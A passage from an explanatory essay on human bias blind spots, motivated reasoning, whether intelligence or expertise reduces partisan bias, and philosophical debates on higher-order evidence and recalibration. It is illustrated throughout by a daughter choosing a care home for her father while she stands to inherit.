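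The remaining explanation is self-enhancement, in which people overlook their own biases because they like to think well of themselves. Cruz and Mata (2025), in *Motivated bias blind spot*, found that people had a smaller blind spot for a bias when its description emphasised its good consequences rather than its bad ones. The airport survey had already found a blind spot for undesirable biases but not for more acceptable ones. However, the undesirable biases in that survey also tended to be hard to notice in oneself, so the result could also be due to the introspection illusion. Cruz and Mata changed only the description, so their study gives better evidence that self-enhancement plays a part.

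Mandel and colleagues tested the introspection explanation against two rivals in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. Participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.40 in the second. Both effects are less than half the size of the effect in the 2021 replication.

In an earlier experiment by Pronin and Matthew Kugler, people reported that they judged their own bias mainly by looking inward and other people's mainly by how people generally behave. Participants in Mandel and colleagues' study instead said they relied more on general behaviour in both cases, though by a slightly smaller margin when judging themselves. The difference between how much a person relied on introspection for herself and for others explained only about 1% of the variation in blind spots.

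That counts against introspection as the main reason some people have larger blind spots than others. It is weaker evidence about how people judge themselves, because the researchers had to ask participants how they had arrived at their ratings, which people may not know if Nisbett and Wilson were right.

The first rival explanation was that people who claim to be less biased really are. Participants in the second experiment completed tasks that measured six of the biases. People with larger blind spots were no less biased on five of the six. The exception was the halo effect, the tendency to judge a person's other qualities more favourably because of one good quality, such as attractiveness. Participants who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots, but lower actual bias didn't explain why. Each participant saw only one version of each task, so the experiment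 measured individual bias roughly and could have missed a weak relationship between bias and blind spot size.

The other rival explanation was that the survey partly produced the blind spot. A typical question tells participants that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, then asks how biased the average person is. A cooperative participant will more or less repeat what she has just read. She has read nothing about herself, so her rating of herself is less constrained. Mandel and colleagues correctly predicted that most ratings of others would fall above the middle of the scale and that self-ratings would vary more. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, and 50% rated themselves above it.

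This explanation did best in their tests, but the tests were not very demanding. Ratings would show much the same pattern if people believed that bias was common and disagreed about whether they were exceptions. The survey's wording also doesn't easily explain the study with the made-up test scores, where students judged a particular partner whose score and opinion they could see. The wording could still make the blind spot look larger than it is.

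For the daughter, whether she would notice a bias of her own matters more than how she compares with other people. She could rate herself and her brother as equally biased and be wrong about both.

### Using a method one knows is biased

People might miss their own bias because nothing draws their attention to it. Hansen, Gerbasi and colleagues (2014) ruled out this explanation in *People Claim Objectivity After Knowingly Using Biased Strategies* by having participants use a plainly biased method. In one experiment, participants learned that they had done badly on a test and then judged its quality, some by concentrating on its weaknesses.

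In two other studies, participants rated the artistic merit of 80 paintings. According to Pacific Standard's *What, Me Biased?*, 74 Princeton undergraduates took part in the first and 85 adults recruited online in the second. Half of the participants pressed a button to see the artist's name before rating each painting, while the others never saw a name. The researchers attributed half of the paintings to famous artists and half to people whose names they had found in a phone book.

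Students who saw the names rated the paintings with famous names higher than the others. Students who didn't see the names rated the two sets equally, so the names had caused the difference. Those who had seen the names agreed that this way of judging paintings invited bias, but they considered their own ratings just as objective as the other students considered theirs.

The researchers warned the online participants that famous names could raise their ratings, and asked them how biased they expected to be. After using the method, the participants were more convinced of their objectivity than before.

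The raters may have believed that they had corrected for the famous names. Trying to would have been sensible, since a person who knows that her scales read two kilos too heavy can subtract two kilos. But their ratings still favoured the famous names, so any correction they made was too small. The daughter might likewise admit that reading the price lists first was a bad way to begin, and still be certain that the prices didn't influence her.

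### Biases that people admit to

People sometimes recognize their own bias, and Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) found a systematic case of this in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*. They count a belief as biased if the benefits or costs of holding it, and not only the evidence, influenced whether the person accepted it. Kunda's account implies that people won't knowingly hold such beliefs, because they need to think a neutral observer would accept their reasons. Cusimano and Lombrozo suspected that people make an exception when the benefit is moral.

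In their first two studies, 347 adults considered claims such as "God exists" and "people have free will". They rated their evidence for each claim and said whether believing it would have moral benefits, such as making them a better friend or more useful to society, or practical ones, such as making their lives easier or making people like them more. When participants thought their evidence didn't favour a claim, they believed it only 17% of the time. This rose to 43% for the fifth of claims with the highest moral value, and participants generally felt justified in believing them. Practical benefits made no such difference.

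Cusimano and Lombrozo tested whether people notice a moral bias while it is affecting them. They had 1,070 participants read about one of two real studies from the 1990s on tipping in Houston restaurants. The two studies used very similar methods, but one reported that white customers left larger tips than other customers, and the other reported no difference. Some participants learned only the aims and methods of the study they read about, while others also learned its results.

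Participants who didn't know the results rated the quality of the study that found a difference at 3.84 out of 7, while those who knew them rated it at 3.49. The study that found no difference got about 3.6 whether or not participants knew its results. Participants' earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain this, because people in a pilot survey had leaned slightly towards expecting a difference and weren't at all confident about it.

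Cusimano and Lombrozo then asked participants how much their judgement of the study had been influenced by their view of whether it is disrespectful to form beliefs about people's tipping based on their race. Those who had read that the study found a racial difference rated this influence at 4.24 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.59 among those who had read about the study without its results. Across all groups, 74% said their view about disrespect had influenced them by the right amount.

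In a third study, 700 people each read the results of one of the two papers. Of those who read that there was no difference, 70% accepted the finding, compared with 53% of those who read that there was a difference. Participants then rated how much this moral concern had affected them and the other participants. People who had accepted the finding of a difference showed the usual blind spot, with ratings of 3.60 for themselves and 4.70 for others. The blind spot disappeared among those who hadn't accepted it, who gave themselves and others almost the same rating, between 4.5 and 4.6. Participants still thought they were less prone to wishful thinking than other people.

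The last study, with 800 people, used research on puberty blockers for adolescents with gender dysphoria. Participants again recognised and approved of the influence of their moral concerns, here about which mistake would do more harm. This resembles Mele's account of people who demand more evidence for one conclusion than for the other because of the consequences of being wrong, except that these participants knew they were doing it and thought they should.

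These participants may not have observed the bias itself. The researchers had just asked them how disrespectful such beliefs are, and repeated each participant's answer when asking about its influence. Someone who remembered disliking the result could have inferred the bias from that, as Nisbett and Wilson would predict. Cusimano and Lombrozo did check that people weren't claiming any bias that sounded virtuous, and found that reports of a similar concern about judging people by their sex didn't vary between the groups. But guessing would have produced the same pattern, because the unwelcome result was about race. Either way, the reports tracked the bias, which is what matters to anyone who has to rely on them.

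The exception covers moral stakes, such as treating people with respect or protecting them from harm. It doesn't cover wishful thinking or making one's own life easier, and the studies didn't test financial motives. A daughter who had promised never to put her father "somewhere cheap" might admit that her promise made her less critical of the expensive home, and add that she was glad it did. The daughter who stands to inherit has no such reason to be proud. She could even admit to a moral bias that hides her financial one, by saying that her father would have wanted to leave something to his grandchildren.

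People can be partly aware of a bias they aren't proud of, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment were, but those agents greatly underestimated its size. If the daughter felt slightly biased towards the cheaper home, her actual bias may have been stronger than she realised.

### "I looked for bias and found none"

Suppose the daughter asks herself, as honestly as she can, whether the inheritance has affected her judgement, and she finds no sign that it has. This is evidence that she is unbiased only if unbiased people are more likely than biased people to find nothing. Like the clean entrance hall, it is weak evidence if the difference is small.

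Suppose that 600 of 1,000 daughters in her position are biased, and that 95% of the unbiased daughters and 85% of the biased ones find no sign of bias when they look inward. That makes 380 unbiased daughters and 510 biased ones, so 57% of those who find nothing are biased. Finding nothing should therefore lower the daughter's estimate of the chance that she is biased only from 60% to 57%. If biased and unbiased daughters found nothing equally often, her estimate should stay at 60%, however common or rare it was to find nothing.

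With the same figures, 90 biased daughters and 20 unbiased ones would find some sign of bias. A daughter who found one should raise her estimate of the chance that she is biased to 82%. Because she might find a sign, looking can be worthwhile even though finding nothing means little.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for people choosing care homes. The experiment with the paintings is perhaps the closest guide. In it, students who had used a biased method felt no less objective than students who hadn't, though with only 74 participants the experiment couldn't rule out a small difference. Cusimano and Lombrozo's results suggest that what a person says about her own bias deserves more weight when the bias comes from her moral views.

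Searching her conscience for a whole evening wouldn't help much either. If the first search missed the bias because the bias left no trace in her thoughts, a second search will probably miss it too. Ten searches would count as ten pieces of evidence only if each had an independent chance of finding the bias.

She would learn more by checking her behaviour, as her brother would. Suppose that 70% of biased daughters but only 20% of unbiased ones have left an awkward document unread. Of the 1,000 daughters, 180 biased and 320 unbiased ones would have no such document. If she found that she had read everything, the chance that she was biased would fall from 60% to 36% (180 out of 500). The check wouldn't work if she first opened the inspectors' email in order to pass, because that wouldn't explain why she had left it unread for so long.

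When a daughter tells her brother that she has examined her motives and they are fine, he learns no more than she did by examining them. Even if he believes she is sincere, he should hardly change his mind about whether an inheritance influenced her judgement. But he shouldn't treat her denial as a sign of guilt, because she would have said the same thing if her judgement had been perfectly fair.

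## Are more intelligent or better trained people less affected?

If the daughter can't vouch for her own motives, she might point to her abilities instead. Suppose she is an accountant who has spent twenty years finding mistakes in other people's figures, and her brother has always thought her the clever one. She tells him that, with her experience, she would have noticed if she were fooling herself. That should reassure him only if people who reason well are also less easily swayed by what they want.

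### Intelligence and taking one's own side

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability do somewhat better on many of the classic puzzles that psychologists use to demonstrate biases in judgement. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether such people also see themselves more realistically. Participants read about several of these biases and rated how prone they and other people were to each. If anything, the more able participants had a slightly larger blind spot, which is the tendency to see oneself as less biased than others.

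The size of a participant's blind spot was generally unrelated to how biased she was on the tasks, much as Mandel and colleagues found later, so participants who saw themselves as less biased than other people were generally not justified in doing so. West and colleagues found that clever people are no better at recognising that a bias applies to them. They did not find that clever people are more biased, although some accounts of the study claim this.

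Most of those puzzles also give people no reason to prefer one answer. In *Natural Myside Bias Is Independent of Cognitive Ability* (2007), Stanovich and West used questions that do. They asked more than 1,400 university students to judge factual claims related to their own habits or beliefs, such as smoking or religion. Smokers, for instance, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. Across eight comparisons, Stanovich and West found very little evidence that such gaps were smaller among the more able students. With Maggie Toplak, they reviewed the wider research in 2013 and concluded that favouring one's own side has very little to do with intelligence.

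University students vary less in ability than the general population, so a weak relationship between ability and the gap would have been hard to detect. Some of the gap could also reflect different earlier beliefs rather than wishes, as in the experiments on capital punishment. Whatever the cause, greater intelligence did little to reduce the gap.

### How skill can serve a wish

One likely reason is that, as Kunda argued, people need to justify a welcome conclusion before they can accept it. Someone who is good at building arguments can justify more of these conclusions.

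Suppose the expensive home charges 90,000 a year, the cheaper one charges 60,000, and the father has 450,000. The accountant works out that his money would last five years in the expensive home and seven and a half in the cheaper one. If he lives for six years, he will run out of money in the expensive home and have to move when he is at his frailest. This is a good argument, and her brother can't fault the arithmetic, but it depends on the assumption that their father will live for six years. If he is likely to live for four, he can afford either home. She didn't try four, because six had already given her an answer she was happy with. A daughter who was bad with figures would have had to rely on a weaker argument, such as their father's dislike of fuss.

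Skill can also make it harder to deceive oneself. An accountant would see through a sloppy calculation that might satisfy someone else. The argument she found may also be right, since her father could well outlive his money. To avoid bias, she has to examine the arguments for both homes equally hard. An intelligence test doesn't measure whether she does this, because people taking the test have no reason to prefer one answer over another.

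There is some direct evidence that people use their ability more to support their own views than to consider opposing ones. David Perkins and colleagues asked people to write down their thoughts on disputed social questions, and reported in 1991 that those with higher IQs gave more reasons for their own side but hardly any more for the other.

### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, made a stronger claim, which is that people who are good with numbers are more biased on political questions than people who aren't. They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, meaning the ability and the inclination to reason carefully with numbers. Each participant then saw the results of an invented study. One version was about a new cream for skin rashes:

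| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84% of those who didn't (107 out of 128), so the people who used it were more likely to get worse. Someone who noticed only the 223 could wrongly conclude that the cream works. In another version the researchers swapped the column headings, which reversed the right answer. Two more versions used the same numbers to show whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or hadn't banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

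Most participants (59%) got the task wrong. When the table was about skin cream, politics made no difference and numeracy helped a great deal. Even so, only 48% of people in the top half of the numeracy scores answered correctly, and only the top tenth reached 75%.

When the table was about guns, liberal Democrats did better if the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservative Republicans did better if the data showed that it increased crime. Highly numerate people were much more likely than others to find the right answer when it suited their politics, but had no clear advantage when it didn't. Less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their side than when it went against it. Among the highly numerate, the gap was 45 points.

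Kahan and colleagues explain this by saying that people stop thinking when they reach an answer they like. A Republican who glances at the table and thinks it shows that the gun ban failed can stop there. If the ban seems to have worked, she has a reason to look again, and if she is good with numbers she may find that her first impression was wrong. A less numerate Republican would like to find that too, but doesn't know how. If participants had picked their party's answer without looking at the numbers, the less numerate would have done as well as the others whenever that answer was right.

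The researchers don't regard this as foolish. One citizen's opinion about gun laws has no effect on crime, but she could lose friends if it differs from theirs, so she may be better off believing what her group believes. The daughter is in a similar position because her father would bear most of the consequences of her mistake, but her opinion, unlike the citizen's, does affect the outcome, since it decides where he lives.

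### What other researchers found

The claim that skill makes people more biased always depended on a rather imprecise estimate. The gaps of 45 and 25 points differ by 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could easily have been very small.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with about 3,000 participants. It did not find the general increase in political bias with numeracy that Kahan and colleagues' explanation predicts.

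Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, cite six independent replications that failed, three with mixed results, including the one by Persson and colleagues, and one that succeeded, in Australia. Kahan and Peters had replied to earlier failures by arguing that the samples were too small and didn't represent ordinary Americans. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore used a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, after checking with one of the original researchers that it would meet the objection. They tested five political topics, including gun control.

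Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. This gap was about the same for people who were good with numbers and people who weren't. Numerate people did better than others whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among the less numerate and 2 among the more numerate, although this difference could be due to chance. Adjusting for what participants already believed about each policy reduced the overall gap only to about 8 points, so those beliefs don't seem to explain most of it.

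Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 people online and also found no clear sign that numeracy increased political bias. But when they grouped participants by their prior beliefs about the gun ban or the skin cream, instead of by their politics, the more numerate favoured their own view more. This happened even with the cream, on which no party has a position. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and Stagnaro and colleagues had looked for a similar effect of prior beliefs without finding one. In two of the four versions of Yu and Opfer's task, the more numerate participants also did worse, an odd result that raises doubts about the sample.

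Follow-up studies still find the bias, but they mostly don't support the claim that numerate people are more biased. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) draw the same conclusion from them in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. Their own two experiments, which used a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for extremism, suggest that the difficulty of the table matters. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly. Printing percentages in the table reduced it substantially, because the table then showed the answer and was harder to misread in the way people wanted.

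### How much more should her brother trust her?

If the gap doesn't grow with skill, the accountant's skill doesn't make her more biased, though she had hoped for better news. Suppose she wants the cheaper of two care homes, and reads figures about them correctly 80% of the time when they favour that home and 71% of the time when they favour the other. The percentages are invented, apart from the gap of about 9 points. Her brother starts out thinking the figures are equally likely to favour either home, and she tells him they favour the cheaper one. She would say so 80% of the time if it were true and 29% of the time if it weren't, so he should now be about 73% sure that it is true (0.80 / 1.09).

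If she were less numerate, and right only 60% and 51% of the time, the same report should leave him only 55% sure. Her skill is therefore a good reason to listen to her, but it hasn't removed the effect of her wish. If the accountant reported that the figures favoured the expensive home, he should be 78% sure (0.71 / 0.91), because she would be less likely to report that by mistake.

If Kahan and colleagues had been right about the size of the gap, he should trust the accountant much less. If she were right about welcome figures 90% of the time and unwelcome ones 45% of the time, she would raise his confidence in the cheaper home only to 62%.

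### Knowing a lot about politics

Knowledge might matter more than numeracy, since people need facts to argue with. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge asked students to judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Although told to be fair, the students rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent their effort finding objections to the others. When they could choose whose arguments to read, they tended to pick sources on their own side. By the end, many held their original views more strongly, especially those who had started with strong opinions and those who knew the most about politics.

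A knowledgeable student can think of more objections, so this is what one would expect if people use knowledge to justify what they already believe. But knowledgeable people may also have better grounds for their opinions, in which case it could be reasonable for them to give less weight to a weak opposing argument.

In *The Politics of Motivation* (2012), James Druckman accepted the experiment as sound but thought it might greatly overstate how common such reasoning is in political life, because its setting encouraged students to defend a position. They stated their opinions on two heated issues before judging arguments about them, and they had little to gain from getting the answer right.

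Later experiments support him. In *What Motivates Reasoning?*, Eric Groenendyk and Yanna Krupnikov found that people argued against information and became more polarised when the researchers labelled it "political", but showed no sign of wanting to argue without the label. Little and Nunnari's participants were also more biased once they knew which side they would have to argue. If the daughter treats the conversation with her brother as a debate, her knowledge of care homes will help her win it. She might use the same knowledge differently if he asked her to help him choose a home for someone else's father.

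### Professional reasoners

If training helps, philosophers should be less affected than most people, because they study arguments for a living and many of them specialise in the questions on which researchers have tested them.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral puzzles to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person, in one case, or pushes one person into its path, in the other. Many people think diverting it is acceptable and pushing someone isn't, but they are more likely to judge the two alike if they consider the pushing case first. The order affected the philosophers as much as everyone else.

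The order also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect. A philosopher who had just judged the two trolley cases alike had less reason to accept this principle. If asked why she rejected it, she would presumably have given an argument that didn't mention which case she read first.

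In a further study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers were also no less affected if they said that they were familiar with the puzzles or with research on the effects of wording, that they were experts on the issue, or that they had already held a stable opinion about it.

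None of these philosophers had a stake in the order of the puzzles, so the experiments can't show how strongly a wish would affect them. But they show that an irrelevant influence can affect even highly trained people, who can then adopt a principle that fits the resulting judgement. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that philosophers are as open to rationalisation as other people, and perhaps more so. Philosophers are practised at constructing arguments and know many principles to base them on, and in much of philosophy no result will ever prove them wrong.

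Judges seem to be less affected when they are interpreting the law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (2016), Dan Kahan and another group of colleagues asked 253 sitting judges, as well as lawyers, law students and members of the public, to interpret statutes. The public's answers varied with their cultural values, and the law students' answers varied nearly as much, but those of the judges and lawyers didn't. Yet the same judges were as divided as the public over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, so their training had apparently taught them how to read a statute without making them less partisan in general. The judges also had nothing to gain from either reading, whereas lawyers with a client tend to favour the client's side.

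### What each credential is worth

When the daughter says she is rational enough to make this decision, she could be appealing to her intelligence, her knowledge of bias or her knowledge of care homes. Her brother should draw a different conclusion from each.

Her intelligence gives him a reason to think she has done the sums correctly and understood the inspection report. If she had no preference about the answer, that might be all he needed. But her intelligence gives him very little reason to think that her wish has influenced her less than it would have influenced anyone else.

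If she has read widely about motivated reasoning, she should know why visiting the homes again may not help and why her sincerity proves so little. That might persuade her to accept a safeguard that other people would find insulting. But she can't rely on that knowledge alone, because philosophers who knew about the effects of wording were still affected by them.

Expertise in the subject gives her brother the most reason to trust her judgement, but only on questions it covers. Suppose she were a nurse who had sent many patients to care homes and seen how they got on. She would know whether one carer for twenty residents at night is dangerous, and the price of the home would influence her answer less. He should take her seriously about that, even though she stands to inherit. He has much less reason to believe her when she says that their father won't mind the traffic, because nursing hasn't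 taught her that and she would like it to be true.

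## What should you believe when you have reason to distrust your own reasoning?

Suppose the daughter visits both homes and is 90% sure that the cheaper one is just as good. That evening she reads about the lawsuit experiment, in which people who knew their side before reading the testimony made guesses that favoured it. She realises she has been in the same position since she first saw the price lists. She has learned nothing new about either home. Should she still be 90% sure?

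Higher-order evidence is evidence about how well someone has reasoned. In *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), the philosopher David Christensen gives the example of a hospital doctor who has just diagnosed a patient and prescribed treatment when a nurse mentions that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor knows that tired people make mistakes, so she becomes less confident in the diagnosis and checks it again.

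Philosophers more often use the example of a pilot. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, Aisha is flying a small plane and correctly calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get it right only half the time. Like the daughter, she can't settle the doubt by checking how clearly she seems to be thinking.

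### A doubt about the reasoner

Ordinary counterevidence, by contrast, bears on the conclusion or on the evidence for it. If Aisha saw fuel leaking from a wing, she would have evidence that she won't reach Hawaii. Anyone relying on the fuel gauge would have to reconsider on learning that it was stuck. The risk of hypoxia has no bearing on the fuel or the gauge, so a colleague on the ground who had made the same calculation from the same readings could stay confident, even after hearing about Aisha's altitude. Similarly, a cousin with nothing to inherit who had visited both homes and reached the daughter's view wouldn't need to change it on learning about the daughter's inheritance.

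Higher-order evidence can also mislead someone whose reasoning was sound. Christensen imagines volunteering for an experiment on a drug that makes 80% of people get logic puzzles wrong almost every time, though they feel normal. While he waits, the researchers ask him, for practice, what follows if all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He answers confidently that Ferdinand is not a bull. They then tell him that they had already put the drug in his coffee.

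He is immune to the drug, and his answer follows with certainty from the facts. Christensen thinks he should lose confidence anyway, since only about one in five people who take the drug get such answers right. Christensen asks whether it would be reasonable to bet heavily on the answer, or, if the question had been about the right dose for a critically ill patient, whether it would be acceptable to write the prescription without asking someone else to check it.

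He can't show that he is immune by arguing that the drug makes people get answers wrong and his answer is obviously right, because people who aren't immune argue in the same way. Christensen concludes that he has to set aside his reasons for the answer, at least partly, even though they are excellent. Philosophers call this requirement Independence. When someone judges how reliable a piece of her reasoning is, she must not rely on that reasoning. The daughter would break this requirement if she said, "I compared the homes carefully and the cheaper one really is as good, so the inheritance can't have misled me."

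The daughter's case differs from the pilot's because an inheritance mainly casts doubt on the conclusion that would save her money, while hypoxia makes any conclusion doubtful. Aisha would have had the same reason to distrust herself if she had decided that she was short of fuel. But if the daughter had decided that only the expensive home would do, learning how a stake can affect judgement would give her much less reason to reconsider, unless she was afraid of seeming greedy.

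### Lowering one's confidence

Christensen and the philosophers Adam Elga and Miriam Schoenfield all defend some form of the view that Aisha should become less confident. Elga's rule, which he wrote for disagreements, is that your confidence in your answer should match the chance you would have assigned to being right before you thought about the question, given what you know about the circumstances. For Aisha that is 50%. The best argument for this view is that she would be reckless to set off across the Pacific relying on her calculation, which is hard to explain if she is entitled to be sure the calculation is right.

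The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that matching your confidence to your reliability makes being rational too easy. Suppose Anton and Ana have the same evidence. Anton reads it correctly and concludes that a claim is true, while Ana misreads it and concludes that the claim is false. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Ana seems to be as rational as Anton, even though she misread the evidence. Christensen replies that she responded well to the news about her reliability but is still less rational overall than someone who made no mistake.

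Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz proposed that both should be 60% confident in whichever conclusion the evidence favours, which is Anton's. This gives Anton credit for reading the evidence correctly, but Ana can't follow the advice because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* points out, she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. She therefore doesn't know which conclusion to be 60% confident in. The daughter would have the same problem if someone told her to be moderately confident in whatever a fair comparison of the homes supports.

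Lowering one's confidence can also conflict with logic. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware* (2021), Christensen describes a pilot, Amelia, who works out from two facts about her friends' birthdays that a third must be true. She then notices that she is at an altitude that could impair her reasoning. She still has no reason to doubt the two facts, which are on a note from a reliable friend. But if she becomes less sure of the third, she gives it a lower probability than the two facts together, even though they guarantee it, which is incoherent. Christensen accepts this. He thinks that the requirements of rationality sometimes conflict, and that losing confidence is Amelia's best option even though it isn't perfectly rational. Critics find it odd to say that rationality requires something impossible.

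Schoenfield explains the conflict by distinguishing the best plan to follow from the best plan to make. Someone who must leave the house at 10:30 but always runs late should plan to leave at 10. Likewise, believing whatever the evidence supports would be the best plan if people carried it out perfectly. But people who expect to make mistakes may do better by planning to lower their confidence when they have reason to distrust themselves.

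Schoenfield's argument fits the daughter's case well. She could plan to choose the cheaper home only if it really is as good. That is an excellent plan, but she would think she was following it even if the money had biased her. Horowitz objects that if good results make a plan rational, the best plan for reasoning well might be to eat a sandwich first. The best plan could also vary between people, so Schoenfield's argument may not show that everyone should lower their confidence.

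### Keeping the belief that the evidence supports

Other philosophers think Aisha should still believe she has enough fuel, because her gauges show that she does. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that the alternative leads to a regress. Suppose a person may stop following a rule of good reasoning whenever she has grounds to suspect she has misapplied it. She could have the same suspicion about the rule for when to stop, and about any rule that governs that one. Either this goes on for ever, or some rule still applies despite any such doubt. But if there can be a rule like that, it might as well be the rule that Aisha should always believe what her evidence supports.

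Michael Titelbaum reaches a similar position by a different argument. He assumes that it can't be rational to hold a belief while thinking that it is irrational. He infers that a rational person can't be wrong about what rationality requires of her, though she can still be unsure what situation she is in. In his words, "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality". Whiting, in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, doubts that ordinary people always have good enough grounds for seeing what rationality requires, even if an ideal reasoner would.

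The main objection to keeping the belief is that it looks dogmatic. If Aisha may ignore her altitude because her calculation was correct, a pilot whose calculation was wrong will ignore her altitude too, since each pilot's calculation seems correct to her. Lasonen-Aarnio can correctly reply that the second pilot isn't following her evidence, but this doesn't help either pilot decide what to do.

Kelly's later "total evidence" view is more moderate. He thinks what you should believe depends on how strong the evidence is at each level. If a known practical joker smirks and says he has drugged your coffee, you can probably ignore him. If the cheaper home had lost its licence, the daughter could be sure it was worse, however little she trusted herself. But if she has only a general impression that the residents seemed content, the inheritance should worry her a lot.

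This seems to describe what a fair judge would do, but the daughter has to judge the strength of her own evidence, and motivated reasoning can make weak evidence look strong. She might honestly tell her brother that her evidence about the home outweighs any worry about her motives, when it only looks that strong to her because of those motives.

### Believing something while doubting that it is rational

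The daughter could also take a middle position, staying 90% sure about the home because her visits support that, while accepting that her reasoning was probably poor because the research on bias supports that. She would think, "The cheaper home is just as good, but I probably don't have good enough reason to believe it." Philosophers call this epistemic akrasia, after an old word for acting against one's better judgement. Lasonen-Aarnio, Timothy Williamson and others have argued that it is sometimes rational. One advantage is that each piece of evidence affects only the beliefs it is directly about.

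Horowitz argues that this leads to absurd results. In one of her examples, a detective named Sam works late and concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. His very reliable partner tells him that Sam nearly always misreads forensic evidence when he works late. If Sam remains sure of Lucy's guilt but accepts that his evidence probably doesn't support it, he has to think he reached the truth by luck.

He could even use his own beliefs as evidence that he is reliable. Suppose he works late on 20 cases and remains sure of his conclusion each time. If he checks those conclusions against his own beliefs about who did it, he will seem to have been right every time, and could decide that his partner was mistaken about him. The daughter would be doing the same if she counted every choice she had made for her father as a success because she still agreed with it.

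People who held a belief they considered irrational would also behave strangely. Whiting describes a detective who believes a butler is innocent but thinks this belief is irrational. The detective decides to let the butler go, and advises his colleagues to stop him from doing so.

Lasonen-Aarnio has since argued that such people have a bad habit, even if each of their beliefs fits the evidence, because someone who ignores warnings about her own reasoning will usually end up worse off, even if she is right on this occasion. This view brings Lasonen-Aarnio closer to her opponents, since it would give the daughter a reason to change how she forms beliefs.

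Christensen thinks that akrasia can be rational in unusual cases. Respected professors have taught a student named Dara that only deductive reasoning is rational. He remains confident that his sandwich won't poison him because none of his sandwiches ever has, although he now thinks this reason is irrational. His confidence makes sense because his professors agree that beliefs of this kind are usually accurate. Sam and the daughter can't defend their confidence this way, because tiredness makes Sam's conclusions less likely to be true, and a bias towards the cheaper home would make the daughter more likely to be wrong about it.

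### Why she can't just add a doubt

If the daughter can't set the doubt aside, she might add it to what she already believes, and say she is 90% sure but could well be wrong. There is a mathematical limit on how much doubt she can add this way.

The philosopher Roy Sorensen called a person an "anti-expert" about a claim if she believes it when it is false or doesn't believe it when it is true. Nobody who is consistent and knows what she believes can think that she is an anti-expert about a particular claim. Suppose the daughter believes that the home is good and knows that she believes it. To think she is an anti-expert about that claim, she would have to think that the home is not good, which contradicts her belief. Andy Egan and Elga showed that much the same is true of degrees of belief, and of people who know their own beliefs well but not perfectly.

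In the encyclopedia's entry on self-doubt, Sherrilyn Roush gives an example in which even a small doubt causes trouble. Suppose a person's credence in a claim q is above 0.99, but she also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is badly wrong about q. Being badly wrong means having a credence above 0.99 when q is false, or below 0.01 when q is true.

She knows that her credence in q is above 0.99, so she is certain that it isn't below 0.01. She can therefore be badly wrong only if q is false. But if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that q is false, her credence in q must be below 0.95, which contradicts her starting credence of more than 0.99.

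For the same reason, the daughter can't be 90% sure that the cheaper home is as good and also think there is a 40% chance that she is wrong, because the two probabilities add up to 130%. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that she is wrong, she is only 60% sure.

Egan and Elga conclude that a rational person who gets evidence that she is unreliable should change her belief. She can then think that she was an anti-expert, but not that she still is one. Roush objects that this leaves her without a reason to change her belief. Thinking that only her past self was unreliable doesn't explain why she should revise what she believes now, and thinking that she is unreliable now makes her incoherent.

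Egan and Elga also discuss a teacher with a failing memory who thinks that a student's name is Sarah, then hears someone call her Kate. Suppose he is ten times as likely to hear this if her name isn't Sarah as if it is. If he was 99% sure that her name was Sarah, he should still be 91% sure, but if he had already lowered his confidence to 90% because of his bad memory, he should now be only 47% sure. The earlier adjustment therefore matters a lot. However, as Roush points out, the calculation doesn't explain why his bad memory should have lowered his confidence to 90% rather than to some other number.

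### Recalibration

Roush's own solution treats a person's confidence like the reading on an instrument. Just as someone can correct for scales that read too heavy, the daughter can note that her credence is 0.9 and ask how often such claims are true when people like her hold them at 0.9. A calibration curve gives the answer for each level of confidence. Roush's rule is that a person should move from her original credence to the figure on the curve:

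P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

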